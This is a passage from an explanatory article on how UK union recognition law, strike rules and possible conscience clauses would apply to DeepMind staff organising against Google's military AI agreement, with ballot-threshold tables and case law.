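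6. **Decision.** If more than half the group are union members, the panel may declare the union recognised without a vote. If it holds a ballot, the union needs more yes votes than no votes.
7. **Bargaining procedure.** The two sides agree on how they will negotiate. If they fail, the committee sets a procedure that a court can enforce.

Until April, a union also had to show at the third step that most of the group would probably support recognition, usually with a petition. The Central Arbitration Committee's *New changes due to the Employment Rights Act 2025* (2026) confirms that this requirement no longer applies. WIRED described the DeepMind application as a request to confirm that the unions have enough support for a ballot, so it made the test sound harder than it is. The unions need about 100 members in a group of 1,000, or 120 in a group of 1,200, but have not said how many they have.

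The Central Arbitration Committee granted recognition without a vote 16 times in the year to March 2026 and held 11 ballots, according to its *CAC Annual Report 2025/26* (2026). The DeepMind organisers are asking colleagues to vote, which suggests that they do not yet have more than half the group as members.

A&O Shearman puts the average length of a case at about 22 weeks. At that pace the DeepMind case would end in mid-April 2027, though the average comes from cases under the old rules. Disputes can take much longer. The CWU applied for recognition at an Apple shop in Cambridge in May 2025, and the Central Arbitration Committee ruled in June 2026 that the union was not entitled to it (*Recognition Decision*, 2026).

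Once the committee has accepted a union's application, it cannot accept another from the same union for substantially the same group for three years. If the unions lost a ballot in spring 2027, Google would have released several new generations of Gemini before they could apply again.

### A ballot with 600 votes

Suppose the bargaining unit has 1,200 people and 600 of them vote. Under the current rule, the union needs 301 votes. Under the old rule, according to Clarkslegal's *Trade union law changes from April 2026*, it also needed the votes of at least 40% of the whole unit, which would be 480 votes, or four-fifths of those cast.

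| Yes | No | Yes votes as a share of all 1,200 | Old rule | Current rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 300 | 25% | Union loses | Union loses |
| 301 | 299 | 25.1% | Union loses | Union wins |
| 400 | 200 | 33.3% | Union loses | Union wins |
| 480 | 120 | 40% | Union wins | Union wins |

Under the old rule, abstaining helped an employer almost as much as voting against the union. In a unit of 1,200 workers, the 40% requirement meant the union needed at least 480 votes, so it would have lost with 400 in favour and 200 against. The requirement stopped mattering only when turnout reached 80%, because a majority of 960 votes is already 481.

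If the unit has 1,000 people and 600 vote, the old threshold falls to 400 votes. The current one is still 301.

Under the new rule, a quarter of the staff could decide who negotiates for everyone, including colleagues who never joined the union. The organisers seem aware of this problem, since they told Steinhorn they hoped more than half the office would vote. The law sets no minimum turnout, but a union that won with 301 votes would find it hard to persuade Google that most researchers would support it in a dispute.

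### Staff who oppose the union

Hewett told WIRED that Google had listened to "both those seeking to unionize and those opposed". This statement from the employer is the only public sign of opposition among the staff. No DeepMind employee appears to have argued publicly against the union.

Some staff probably oppose the union, and they could have good reasons. Some researchers may approve of the Pentagon agreement. Others may dislike it but not want a union that also campaigns against Israel, or may prefer to negotiate their own pay, which could be very high for a sought-after researcher. British law does not oblige anyone to join a union, but a recognised union bargains for everyone in the bargaining unit. The union could therefore negotiate holidays for researchers who support the Pentagon contract while demanding that Google end it.

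The supporters are almost as hard to identify. Steinhorn's two sources inside DeepMind were anonymous and described a campaign partly modelled on the Serbian student protests, which avoided having visible leaders. That protects organisers from retaliation but makes it hard for outsiders to judge how many people they speak for.

### Pay, hours and holidays

A union that wins through the committee gains the right to bargain over pay, hours and holidays. According to the committee's guide, the employer must also consult the union about training if the committee sets the bargaining procedure. Military contracts are not among these subjects. Steinhorn reports that DeepMind's lawyers now cite this limit to argue that staff may negotiate over holiday pay and hours but not over which contracts and technologies they work on.

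Google is right that the law can impose bargaining only over pay, hours and holidays. Unite's own *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK*, from the earlier campaign, asked staff to support bargaining over "Pay, Hours & Holidays". Unite's list of common questions at the time included whether that was too limiting. Those subjects suited a campaign about layoffs and pay reviews reasonably well, but they poorly suit one about air strikes.

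Even within the three subjects, the law guarantees only negotiation. Google would have to meet the union and discuss pay, but could still refuse every request.

| Demand | Can the committee impose bargaining over it? | How staff might still get it |
|---|---|---|
| End US and Israeli military use | No | Google decides the cost of keeping the contracts is too high |
| Restore the pledge on weapons and surveillance | No | Google agrees, or changes its principles again |
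| Independent ethics body | No | A voluntary agreement, perhaps with seats for staff |
| Right to refuse projects | Probably not | A new term in employment contracts |

Employers and unions can agree to bargain over anything. Ashfords lists workplace policies, staffing and organisational change as common subjects. Google has no obvious reason to agree to include military contracts, and in May it refused to bargain even over holidays. It might accept something smaller to settle a dispute, such as a joint committee to discuss new uses of Gemini.

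Recognition would not entitle the union to see the April agreement either. An employer must give a recognised union some of the information it needs for bargaining, but only on the subjects the union bargains over. British law also exempts information whose disclosure would harm national security.

Another limit on the union is that it would represent staff in London, while Google also develops Gemini in California and elsewhere. If the London researchers won the right to refuse a task, Google could give it to a team in another country, so their refusal might not stop the Pentagon from getting the work.

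### Pressure beyond the bargaining table

The organisers' greatest advantage is probably that they are hard to replace. They told Steinhorn that departures worry DeepMind's human resources team so much that the laboratory has had no layoffs in years. Liguori imagined a strike by the people who maintain Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT, which she thought the companies could not withstand, but she said no strike was close.

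These claims come from supporters of the union, and Google hires researchers all the time. But Google softened its rule against criticism soon after the October resignations, so bad publicity about its researchers can change its policy on a smaller matter. One reason the employees gave for organising now was that companies may soon say AI can replace researchers too.

In May the organisers spoke of "research strikes", in which staff would keep working but avoid anything likely to improve Gemini significantly. This would be hard for managers to detect, because researchers produce good ideas irregularly anyway. But employees who deliberately withheld their work would probably be taking industrial action. British law protects them from dismissal only if their union has called the action after a proper ballot, which it can hold even if the employer does not recognise it.

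For a strike to be lawful, the dispute must also relate wholly or mainly to matters such as employment terms, dismissals or the division of work. In 1977 the BBC technicians' union threatened to stop the broadcast of the FA Cup final to South Africa in protest at apartheid. The Court of Appeal ruled in *BBC v Hearn* that this was not a trade dispute, because the staff objected to where the pictures were going and not to their own conditions.

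Lord Denning, one of the judges, suggested that the union might have succeeded if it had first asked for a contract term excusing its members from such broadcasts. But in 1982 Lord Cross, in the House of Lords, rejected the idea that a union could turn a political quarrel into a trade dispute just by asking the employer to write it into contracts. Parliament then narrowed the definition of a trade dispute. A strike over the DeepMind demand for a right to refuse projects would still have a better chance in court than a strike to cancel the Pentagon agreement, though the union could not count on winning.

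### What a conscience clause could say

A conscience clause lets an employee refuse certain work on moral grounds and keep their job. The DeepMind organisers told Steinhorn they especially want to be able to refuse work on technology that lets armed forces automate killing without restriction.

The clause could let employees decline work whose main purpose is to help choose or attack human targets, or to carry out mass surveillance. Google would have to offer them comparable work at the same pay, and managers could not count a refusal against them when deciding promotions. An independent person could settle disputes about whether a task falls under the clause.

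The best-known British example is section 4 of the Abortion Act 1967, which says that nobody has a duty to "participate" in an abortion to which they have a conscientious objection. The right does not apply when treatment is necessary to save the woman's life or prevent grave permanent injury. In a legal dispute, the person who objects must prove the objection.

Two senior midwives in Glasgow objected to supervising and supporting the staff who carried out abortions, as well as to carrying them out themselves. In 2014 the UK Supreme Court ruled against them in *Greater Glasgow Health Board v Doogan*. It held that the act uses "participate" to mean taking part in a "hands-on" way, which does not include managing the ward.

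A clause based on this model would protect few of the people who object to the April agreement. It might cover an engineer asked to loosen Gemini's filters for the Pentagon. But a researcher who improves Gemini generally is even less "hands-on" than the midwives were, and has no military task to refuse.

A broader clause could cover any work that an employee reasonably expects to help in a wrongful attack. But it would let almost everyone who works on Gemini refuse almost any task, and no company would accept that. Secrecy makes either version harder to use, because staff without security clearance may not know why someone wants a new feature.

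An emergency exception would be difficult too, because an engineer couldn't see the danger firsthand, as a midwife can with a patient. If the Pentagon said that soldiers would die unless Google fixed a fault that night, the engineer would have to take its word for it.

Turner's draft contract rules included a narrow right of this kind, and Mayrhofer's arrangement for his notice period suggests that individual exemptions are at least practical. An exemption would not have helped Liguori, who objected to the company as a whole.

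French journalists have a right that fits her situation more closely. A 1935 law lets them resign with severance if a newspaper's character or political line changes markedly and the change harms their honour, reputation or moral interests. The newspaper must pay them as if it had dismissed them, normally at least a month's salary for each year of service.

A similar term at DeepMind would not require the company to give up any contract. An employee would only have to show that Google had changed its published commitments, without tracing a particular improvement in Gemini to a particular military strike. Liguori joined in 2023, when the ban on weapons was still in force, and could have relied on its removal in 2025. A researcher who joined after that could use the term only if Google broke a newer promise.
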